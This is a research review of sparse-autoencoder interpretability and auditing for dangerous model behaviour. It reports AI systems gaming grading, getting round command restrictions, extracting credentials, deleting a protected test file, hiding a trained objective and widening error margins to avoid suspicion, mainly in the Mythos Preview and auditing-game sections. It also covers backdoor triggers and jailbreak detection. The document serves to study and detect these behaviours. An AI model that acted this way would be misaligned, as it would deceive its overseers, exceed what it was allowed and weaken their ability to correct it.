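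A dictionary can represent a manifold with a small group of latents that together span it, or tile it with many latents that each cover one region. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and Rager (2026) find that the dictionaries they studied mix the two inefficiently, so a manifold is seldom visible in any single latent. They recommend searching for groups of related latents instead. Some latents in real dictionaries therefore probably tile manifolds, but how many rare features this displaces is unknown.

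### Nested dictionaries

A change to the training objective prevents much of the splitting and absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries at once, each containing the smaller ones, like Russian dolls. Their main version has 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, and so must the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. Training minimises the sum of the errors:

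$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| x - b - \sum_{i \le m} f_i(x)\,d_i \Big\|^2$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of five sizes. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 and the one for "short" comes later. If the general latent goes silent on "short", the smallest dictionary loses the S direction and its error rises. Absorption therefore has a cost that ordinary training lacks.

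The table compares the nested dictionary with an ordinary one of the same width on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token.

| | Ordinary | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The nested dictionaries took about 50% longer to train, but they were also better at isolating a concept so that researchers could remove it without affecting others. Most of their scores held steady or improved as they grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while the scores of other types often got worse.

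The protection depends on the general latent coming in an earlier group than the specific ones. This is likely for first letters, which are common. But a general feature that is itself rare may fall in the last group along with its subtypes, and the nested objective then does nothing to discourage absorption between them. Many features that matter for safety could be rare in this way. Later remedies have not been tested on such features either. *Tree SAE* (2026), which trains dictionaries to learn hierarchies of features, still measures absorption and splitting with first letters.

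Martin-Linares and Ling note that nested dictionaries still contain redundant latents and vary between training runs. They look for a core of latents that remains useful after retraining. They train a nested dictionary on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, rank the latents in its smallest part by attribution, and keep the fewest that account for 90% of the total attribution. They then freeze the encoder directions of those latents, retrain everything else from scratch, and repeat. They ran seven rounds, and 197 latents were selected in both of the last two.

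These 197 latents seem to support the concentration hypothesis, but they do not show that 197 latents explain the model. The 90% refers only to attribution within the smallest part of the dictionary, so rarer latents in the larger parts were not ranked. Freezing the encoder directions also gives the selected latents an advantage in the next round, but a random core of the same size fell almost completely out of use during training, so this advantage does not fully explain why they persisted. The number that persisted also depended heavily on how many latents could be active per token. When 20 to 80 could be active, few survived from one round to the next.

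## Dangerous behaviour traced to a few features

A small core of important latents matters for safety only if dangerous behaviour depends on it. The best evidence that such behaviour can depend on a few latents comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) searched 2.1 million latents for the cause of malicious answers in GPT-4o and narrowed them down to ten. Anthropic has since looked for similar latents in its own models before release, with more mixed results.

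### How bad advice made GPT-4o malicious

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. (Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples.) Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on bad advice also causes it. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers had no such effect.

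Rewarding the model o3-mini for wrong answers also produced dangerous behaviour. The model received only a score for each answer, which carries much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the training draws on something the model already represents. A "bad boy" persona appeared in the written reasoning of some of the resulting models.

### From 2.1 million latents to ten

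Wang and colleagues used a dictionary for the middle layer of GPT-4o, trained on ordinary pre-training text. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that tend to elicit malicious answers, and calculated how much the average activation of each latent had changed:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f_i^{\text{after}}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f_i^{\text{before}}\big]$$

They averaged this change over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 latents with the largest increases. They then tested each one by steering, which means adding a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the activation at every token:

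$$x \;\to\; x + \alpha\, r\, d_i$$

Here $r$ is the typical length of an activation in that layer and $\alpha$ is the strength. Wang and colleagues first used a strength of 0.4 for every latent. For the 40 that caused the most misalignment, they then looked for the highest strength, up to 0.75, that left at most 10% of answers incoherent.

Turning up each of the ten strongest latents made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning each one down made the fine-tuned models less malicious. The most effective one, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that ask a chatbot to play a character without rules. Most of the others respond to sarcasm or fiction. The change in the toxic persona latent alone separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main fine-tuning experiments.

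The size of the increase helped narrow down the latents but was a poor way to rank them. The toxic persona latent ranked tenth by increase, the highest of the final ten, so explaining only the nine latents with the largest increases would have missed all ten. Six of them ranked below 200th.

The filter also ignored latents that became less active. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared four open-weight models before and after similar training. Latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception became more active, while those related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant became less active. Steering a single latent caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could return a misaligned model almost to its original rate of misaligned answers.

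### How much the ten latents explain

Steering shows that a latent can produce or suppress a behaviour, but not how much of the behaviour it accounts for in the fine-tuned model. The toxic persona latent explains only part of the misbehaviour. Turning it up made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, whereas turning up a latent for satire caused factual errors. None of the fine-tuned models misbehaved in a pattern that matched the effect of any one latent.

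Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tests. The model gave no malicious answers to the 44 prompts, but it became more willing to remove safety checks and to claim results from tools it did not have. When they searched again using prompts for these behaviours, they found a latent for deception and another for descriptions of crimes. The toxic persona latent was also more active in this model than in one that did not cheat, and turning it up increased the removal of safety checks but not the false claims about tools. So some latents contribute to several kinds of misbehaviour, but each kind may also depend on some latents of its own.

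Wang and colleagues have good evidence that the toxic persona latent is a cause of the misalignment rather than a symptom. Turning up the latent in the original model made it better at predicting all the sets of wrong advice and worse at predicting almost all the correct ones, so training on wrong advice directly rewards activating it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests for causation more directly by identifying a set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists and comparing their effects with those of the same number of random directions.

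The latent can also give an early warning. It became more active when only 5% of the training examples contained bad health advice or insecure code, but the model gave no malicious answers to the 44 prompts until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

### A model trained to hide its objective

Wang and colleagues knew which behaviour they were trying to explain. But in 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a model's objective without being told what it was. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained that model and repeats most of the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B.

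The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, which are networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. Training had three stages:

1. The model read synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films.
2. Further training rewarded it for exploiting most of these biases.
3. It then learned to conceal the objective when questioned.

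In the replication, the model also exploited biases that the second stage had left out, so it had evidently learned a general aim of scoring well with reward models, not just a list of habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in Anthropic's audit found the hidden objective. Wang and colleagues report that some teams used sparse autoencoders to identify the behaviour and then traced it to the training data, so their success doesn't show what they would have found using the autoencoder without that data. Anthropic had also trained the autoencoder on the synthetic documents, which probably made it more likely to have latents for the biases.

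Other methods also uncovered the objective. When Anthropic prompted the model to write the user's next message, 1.2% of the samples revealed information about the biases. The figure was 11.4% when the prompts described the assistant in the third person. According to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, Anthropic later had AI agents repeat the audit. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a related agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model, uncovered seven of ten behaviours implanted in test models.

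The replication is a better test of an ordinary dictionary, because its autoencoder had not been trained on the synthetic documents. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues examined the 20 latents most active at the start of the model's answers, using prompts from the second stage of training. One fired whenever the model exploited a bias, for example by adding needless decimal places or encouraging the user to vote. In the original Llama, however, the same latent fires mainly on technical text, such as chemistry. It is unclear whether someone who did not know the objective would have recognised what the latent meant, and the replication did not include a new audit to test this.

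Relevant latents are easier to find when the behaviour is already known. A forum post on the replicated model, *When are concealment features learned*, reports 43 latents that fire more when the model conceals its objective than when it confesses. The author found them by comparing 3,573 pairs of answers already labelled as concealing or confessing.

### How much latents help an auditor

*AuditBench* measures each tool's contribution separately. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues used different training methods to make 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a bias towards Russian interests. They also trained each model not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each tool and could make ten guesses about the behaviour.

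The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it used only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which had another AI write varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

Autoencoders did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs without the autoencoder and in eight with it, because latents for regulation and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. With three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs.

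The agent struggled partly because it had trouble interpreting the latents. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results, the autoencoder found latents for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about code. A more capable investigator might do better. These results show that the latents helped this agent little, but they don't show how much information the latents contain.

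### Features in audits before release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview contains the most detailed published use of latents in an audit of a frontier model. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how Anthropic had already compared that model's internal representations at different points in training. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also monitored latents on a large scale during training.

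The search began with a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating to earn reward. An automated system found latents for these concepts by comparing texts that did and did not involve them. Researchers added other latents they had noticed while investigating particular incidents. They then sampled the model's work during training and flagged any transcript in which a latent's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. Because they used the highest activation rather than the average, one brief incident could be enough to flag a long transcript. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded the harmless ones, such as fiction. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

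This process found several real incidents. A latent for strategic manipulation fired while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to grade its work. Latents for stealthy investigation and bypassing security fired as it worked around a restriction on running commands. Separately, researchers examined two coding sessions between Anthropic staff and early versions of the model. In one, the model accidentally saw the answer to a task and then widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. Latents for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation fired as it did so.

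Steering gave less straightforward results than it had for GPT-4o. In one session, the model tried to extract login credentials from a running program's memory while a latent for unsafe and risky code was active. Turning this latent down made the model do the task by ordinary means. Turning it up also reduced the search for credentials, because the model more often recognised the danger and refused. Wang and colleagues selected latents that *increase* misbehaviour when turned up, so their method would probably have rejected this one even though it affected the misbehaviour.

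Comparing the model before and after training was also less informative. Anthropic found no clear correlation between how much a latent's activation changed during post-training (the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) and how much the latent affected misbehaviour. The effects of individual latents often changed during training too. Wang and colleagues had warned that their case was relatively easy because the fine-tuning was brief and narrow and the misbehaviour was prominent. In Mythos Preview, searching the training data for key phrases and commands sometimes explained a behaviour better than looking for an internal cause.

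The dictionary apparently lacked at least one relevant latent. When the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify, a latent for knowingly breaking rules fired, but none of the latents represented awareness of being graded. The output of another tool, which translates activations into text, repeatedly mentioned concerns about grading. Anthropic warns that this tool can invent details, but considers the signal credible because it appeared on about 10% of tokens. It suggests that the dictionary may be too small to contain a latent for this awareness. Anthropic did not test whether the apparent awareness affected the model's actions. It ran these analyses on early versions of the model, so they may not fully represent the final one.

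In a later system card, for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals similarly indicates that it still sometimes takes reckless actions while aware that they are transgressive.

### What the investigators already knew

These cases show that a few latents can strongly influence dangerous behaviour on prompts where it occurs. The same latents might rank low in importance on ordinary text, as the verb-agreement latents in Pythia-70M did. If a latent fires on one token in ten million in ordinary text but one in ten when the model behaves dangerously, and each firing has the same effect, the latent is a million times more important on the dangerous prompts. A short list of latents from such prompts is therefore compatible with both the concentration hypothesis and the tail hypothesis.

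The toxic persona latent still somewhat supports the concentration hypothesis, because it also fires on ordinary text about unpleasant characters. If GPT-4o's dictionary follows the pattern that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude, most of its latents stand for features that occur at least once in about two million tokens. But emergent misalignment may be unusually likely to involve common features, because the training examples never specify the broader misbehaviour and the model has to draw on what it already represents. Training a model to respond to a secret password specifies both the trigger and the response, so the result could depend on much rarer features.

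Wang and colleagues also tested how much their search relied on knowing the behaviour. They repeated the ranking with examples from the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts:

| Latent | Rank on the 44 prompts | Rank on the training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
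| Scathing reviews | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

The four latents with the strongest effects stayed in the top 100, so an auditor who examined all 100 would have found them. This is encouraging, but the auditor would still need the training data that caused the problem and a copy of the model from before that training. To confirm by steering that the latents cause misbehaviour, the auditor would also need a way to measure it.

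The published cases are not a representative sample of dangerous behaviour. Researchers can trace a behaviour to latents only if the dictionary contains them, and searches that find nothing are less likely to become well known. Most of the misbehaviour in these cases was also frequent or deliberately trained in. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, which may make their models easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour developed more gradually.

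Averaging can hide misbehaviour even when the tests trigger it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two harmless versions. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations and scored the models' behaviour. Only one saboteur stood out clearly in the average scores. A human auditor identified the other two by reading some of the highest-scoring conversations. This audit scored behaviour rather than latents, but averaging the change in a latent's activation, or the reconstruction error, can also hide a rare event.

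*AuditBench* includes a model that gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. The auditing agent did not know this trigger. The autoencoder tool examined activations on 50 general prompts, and neither it nor any other tool that used the model's internals helped the agent find the behaviour. The agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had been trained, when it used a tool that made the model write messages as if it were the user. Some of those imagined users said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger.

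## Dangerous behaviour that features and tests can miss

In the audits that succeeded, investigators could usually make the model misbehave and then look for the latents responsible. This approach fails if the dictionary misses what the model represents about the danger, or if the behaviour is so rare that no test prompt triggers it, and researchers have measured both problems.

### Spotting harmful requests

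In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders had done poorly on a practical task. The task was to tell from a model's activations whether a user wants something harmful, even when the request includes a jailbreak (text meant to get round the model's refusals). A prompt counted as harmful whether or not the jailbreak worked. They trained probes on activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using about 4,000 prompts. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, which contains ordinary instructions.

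Smith and colleagues then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training prompts. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as one that quoted a dangerous request but asked only for synonyms of its key words. They expected latents to do well here, because a probe that uses a few meaningful latents has less room to pick up accidental patterns than one that uses all 3,584 entries of the activation.

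A linear probe on the raw activations detected harmful prompts better than probes on one or a few latents. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe on the best single latent could not fit even the training prompts. A probe on about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts.

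One possible cause was the dictionary's training data, which was ordinary pre-training text formatted as user messages, without real conversations. Fine-tuning the dictionary on chats closed about half the gap to the raw-activation probe, and training a new dictionary on chats alone worked about as well. Adding the probes' own training prompts to the fine-tuning text made no significant difference, though the results were noisy enough to hide a small benefit. These prompts should have helped if the dictionary's only problem was a lack of harmful requests in its training data.

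### What the gap between probes shows

A concept can be spread over many latents, so a probe on a few may miss information that the whole dictionary retains. Smith and colleagues therefore also trained linear probes on the full reconstruction.

| Input to the probe | AUROC, familiar prompts | AUROC, unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Reconstruction, original dictionary | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |
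| Reconstruction, dictionary fine-tuned on chats | 0.002 lower | 0.039 lower |

With the original dictionary, the probe ranks about one in 20 pairs of unfamiliar prompts wrongly, compared with about one in 1,000 on the raw activation. A linear probe scores an activation by $w \cdot x$, which splits into a part that comes from the dictionary and a part that comes from the reconstruction error:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot e(x)$$

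If the last term helps separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, someone who explained every latent would still lack information the model has.

This is the simplest explanation for the gap, but there could be others. The probe trained on reconstructions was nearly perfect on familiar prompts, so many directions must fit those prompts about equally well. Training may have picked one that transfers badly to unfamiliar prompts, even if the reconstructions contain a better one. Training a probe on reconstructions of the unfamiliar prompts would show whether the information is gone.

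The model may also not represent harmful intent as a single concept. People decide what counts as harmful, and a probe trained on their labels can combine many weak cues, whereas a dictionary is trained without them. Smith and colleagues take this possibility seriously but find it hard to reconcile with how well the linear probe transfers. The dictionary may also have the right latents but in flawed form, for instance if absorption keeps them from activating on some relevant inputs.

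Accidental patterns in the data also matter. In an early version, a latent that responded to question marks was one of the best, because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed such patterns before the final comparison, since the patterns had probably helped the raw-activation probe as well. Also, a successful probe does not show that the model acts on the information.

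### The same comparison on 113 tasks

The result on one task could be bad luck. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on 113 tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. They tested whether someone who already has five standard methods for raw activations gains anything by also using latents. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score.

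With plenty of training data, this procedure picked latents for 14 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Latents also did not raise the average score when examples were few or one class was much rarer than the other. But the rarer class made up at least 5% of the examples, so the tests do not cover behaviour that occurs once in a million prompts.

Latents also transferred worse to altered text. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. A monitor that relied on a latent like this could pass every English test and still miss the same request in French.

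An earlier study at Anthropic found a slight advantage for probes on latents when it used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the same method, latent probes outperformed raw-activation probes on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2% when they used only the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% after they let the raw-activation probes use the whole prompt too.

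Latents helped find errors in the data. One latent that fired on ungrammatical text conflicted with many labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and a vote of three language models suggested that about a quarter of the labels were wrong. Logistic regression on raw activations also exposed the errors.

The main reply came in 2026. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that the fault lies in the dictionaries that autoencoders learn, and that the idea of sparse features survives. An autoencoder computes its latents in a single step. They instead search for the best sparse combination $h$ separately for each activation $y$, given a dictionary $W$:

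$$\min_h\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|y - Wh\|^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

On artificial data, this search recovered the features almost perfectly when $W$ held the true directions, even in combinations missing from the training data. The search did little better than an autoencoder when $W$ held the autoencoder's directions, because many of them were wrong.

They also give a reason to distrust linear probes. With a million features and 100 active at once, they calculate that a sparse search needs about 920 dimensions to recover the features, while a linear method needs about 20,000. Many language models have around 4,000 dimensions. In artificial data with up to 500 features, a linear probe got 83% of unseen combinations right, compared with 92% for sparse search with a learned dictionary. But the linear probe for harmful intent did almost perfectly on unfamiliar jailbreaks, so linear probes don't seem to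 struggle with this concept.

On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, sparse search averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for an autoencoder and 95.6% for raw activations. It beat the autoencoder on all eight tasks and raw activations on six, though its average lead over raw activations is tiny. The test text resembled the training text, so the experiment does not show whether the method would transfer to new jailbreaks. The paper's own method of learning a dictionary also failed when the artificial data had thousands of features.

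Better autoencoders have not reversed the result either. The dictionaries in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) outperform older ones on a narrower benchmark, but only marginally on the 113 tasks. A high score would also be ambiguous, because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that dictionaries with some parts left random do nearly as well at probing as fully trained ones.

### Behaviours too rare for ordinary tests

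Probing for harmful intent at least starts with examples. Suppose instead that a model does something harmful on one query in a hundred million. In a billion queries, this will happen ten times on average. The chance of seeing it at all in 100,000 test prompts is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-8})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.001$$

or 0.1%. Seeing it with 95% probability would take about 300 million prompts. If 100,000 tests find nothing, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000, which would still allow 30,000 harmful answers in a billion queries.

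The rate per query is an average over prompts, and very different models can have the same average:

| Share of prompts at risk | Chance of a harmful answer on each | Rate per query |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 million | 100% | One in 100 million |
| One in 10,000 | One in 10,000 | One in 100 million |
| All | One in 100 million | One in 100 million |

Sampling many answers to each test prompt will eventually expose dangerous behaviour, but only if the test set includes a prompt that can trigger it. A set of 100,000 prompts contains about ten such prompts if they occur once in 10,000, but almost certainly none if they occur once in 100 million.

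### Estimating rare outputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a small version of the problem in models with one, two or four layers. They generated random prompts, such as strings of Python tokens, and asked how often a model's top prediction was one particular token. For each model and type of prompt, they measured the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion prompts. They then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

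Importance sampling draws prompts from a different distribution $q$, in which the rare output is more common, and corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right]$$

A prompt that is 1,000 times as likely under $q$ as under the original distribution $p$ counts a thousandth as much. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find changes to the prompt that favour the target token $t$.

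Their main alternative splits each final-layer activation into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part of every activation with the second part of every other. With 65,536 activations this gives 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. The method does not need to find any prompt that produces the token, but it assumes that the two parts are independent, which uncorrelated parts need not be.

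Importance sampling was the most accurate method, followed by recombination. Before scoring, however, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, partly because many estimates were zero. Nobody could make this adjustment for a real danger, because the true probabilities would be unknown. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the methods without it. Importance sampling often found no suitable prompt for the rarest tokens and returned zero, while recombination tended to overestimate the probabilities.

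Their own method also works on activations. It breaks the rare event into stages and multiplies the probabilities of passing each one, so nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance, give a probability of one in a billion. It was less biased than recombination, but its errors varied more from token to token, and some estimates were far too low. A developer who is more worried about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm might still prefer recombination.

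Estimating an output's probability from a model's activations is appealing because finding a prompt that produces the output can be infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. If a model misbehaved only after a secret password, finding the password would be similarly hard. So far, these methods have worked only on small models and single-token outputs.

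### Rare answers to ordinary requests

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to whole answers. They first had five safety-trained models each answer 313 harmful requests 10,000 times, without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 sampled answers was harmful for 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

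An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and with so many answers per request, even rare mistakes matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge makes such mistakes less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

Angell and colleagues steered each model along a single direction linked to refusal so that they wouldn't have to sample so many answers. This made harmful answers common, and they then reweighted the results. For most requests, estimates from 1,000 steered samples agreed well with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. The method can fail if the steered model reaches the harmful answer in only some of the possible ways. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which changes the model's weights instead of steering it, calls this under-coverage.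 If the original model has two equally likely ways to produce the behaviour and the altered model almost never uses one of them, a typical estimate will be half the true probability.

### Forecasting from the worst test prompts

Importance sampling requires some way of producing the behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict it from test prompts on which it has not yet occurred. For each prompt they measure an elicitation probability $p$, the chance that the model responds with the behaviour. They convert it to a score $\psi$ and assume that, among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share scoring above $\psi$ falls along a straight line:

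$$\psi = -\log(-\log p), \qquad \log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. On such a line, $-\log p$ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-8}$ and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and the forecast repeats this at every step:

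| Number of prompts | Forecast for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.003% |
| 100,000 | 0.04% |
| 1 million | 0.3% |
| 1 billion | 9% |

In one set of tests, Jones and colleagues forecast the chance that Claude models would give a specific piece of dangerous chemical or biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict this chance for the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 prompts to predict the riskiest of 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a lognormal distribution.

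They also forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions under different system prompts. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it rose to 0.14 when no test prompt had made the model favour the bad option. Developers most need a forecast in those cases, and there the simpler method's error was only slightly larger, at 0.18.

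The forecast assumes that the riskiest prompts in use continue the pattern in the test set. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast can be far too low when users send a rare kind of prompt that the tests lack. On real prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest chance that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

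A better forecasting formula would not necessarily help, because scores on common prompts may contain almost no information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst cases follow the forecast line. This cut the forecast's squared error 14- to 60-fold in two artificial settings. The training needs a risk score for each prompt, so it can only help with dangers that someone has thought to score.

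### Rare triggers and rare features

Dangerous behaviour is likely to be rare, partly because developers train away the failures they notice, which tend to be the common ones. Some triggers, such as a secret password, are also rare by design. Wu and Hilton discuss a more worrying case, in which a model behaves badly only when it detects signs that it has left training.

But the tail hypothesis is about features, and a behaviour with a rare trigger can still depend on common features. Harmful acts mostly rely on abilities that a model uses all the time, such as writing code, making plans and persuading people. The persona latents in GPT-4o also fired on ordinary fiction. In the models that Angell and colleagues tested, steering along a single direction made rare harmful answers common. This direction is linked to refusal, which is common in chats.

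Jailbreaks are an example of a rare trigger that acts on common features, because the model still represents what the user wants even when the wording of the attack may be new. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) finds that attacks suppress certain attention heads involved in refusal, while other heads continue to represent the request as harmful. The near-perfect probe on Gemma's raw activations fits this finding.

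Some behaviour may be rare only because it depends on an unlikely random choice of word, with no unusual feature involved. For example, a model that nearly always refuses may occasionally sample an unlikely first word, such as "Sure", and then continue as it would after any answer that began that way.

A secret password is different, because the model has to recognise one particular string. The feature that recognises it could be as rare as the password, although the behaviour it triggers uses common features. If queries average 1,000 tokens, a password in one query in 100 million appears once in 100 billion tokens, which is about 8,500 times rarer than the rarest concepts likely to have a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary. Someone looking for the password before release would probably find no latent for it.

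Monitoring the model in use could still catch the harmful act even if no one knows the trigger, but common features also fire on harmless text. Suppose a latent for deception fires on all ten harmful answers in a billion, but also on one in every 10,000 ordinary answers, mostly fiction. The monitor would raise about 100,000 alarms, and only ten would be real. If the harmful act is a subtle bug in otherwise normal code, common features might not distinguish it at all.

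The best evidence is therefore stronger for rare triggers and outputs than for rare features. A direct test would be to train a model to misbehave after a password, build a dictionary from text in which the password is very rare, and ablate the common latents on prompts that contain it. If the misbehaviour stopped while ordinary abilities survived, explaining the common features would cover much of the danger, even though the trigger remained unknown.

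## The proposal to rely only on the part of a model that is understood

Current tools always leave part of a model unexplained. Developers could try to explain that part too, run the model without it, or prove a limit on how much it can affect the output.

### Listing every feature

Elhage and colleagues described the first option in 2022, and it became known as enumerative safety. If researchers could list all of a model's features, they could check the list for dangers, including ones nobody had thought of. Elhage and colleagues expected even a safe model to have a feature for deception, because any model that represents the world needs to represent bad behaviour too. A claim of safety would therefore have to be about circuits, for example that no feature for deception helps determine what the model tells its user.

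Establishing this would require:

1. a list of every feature, however rare
2. a correct account of what each feature represents
3. knowledge of every circuit that the features for deception take part in
4. evidence that all of this also holds on inputs unlike any that researchers have tested.

The last requirement rules out explanations that hold only for one kind of text, as most circuits do.

A model has too many possible internal states to check one by one. Even if each of the 2,304 numbers in a Gemma-2-2B activation could take only two values, there would be about $10^{693}$ possible activations. Bricken and colleagues see no way to search such a space unless it splits into parts that people can understand separately.

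Dictionary latents may not be the right parts to divide a model into. Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argues that the features a model computes with need not form a dictionary for its activations. His earlier example, in the comments on the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), is a model that draws animals using 50 variables, such as size, furriness and tail length. A sparse autoencoder might find latents for giraffes and elephants, even though the part of the model that draws does not represent giraffes. Setting the 50 variables by hand could make the model draw a unicorn, even if no latent stands for one. A list of latents could therefore look complete without covering everything the model can do.

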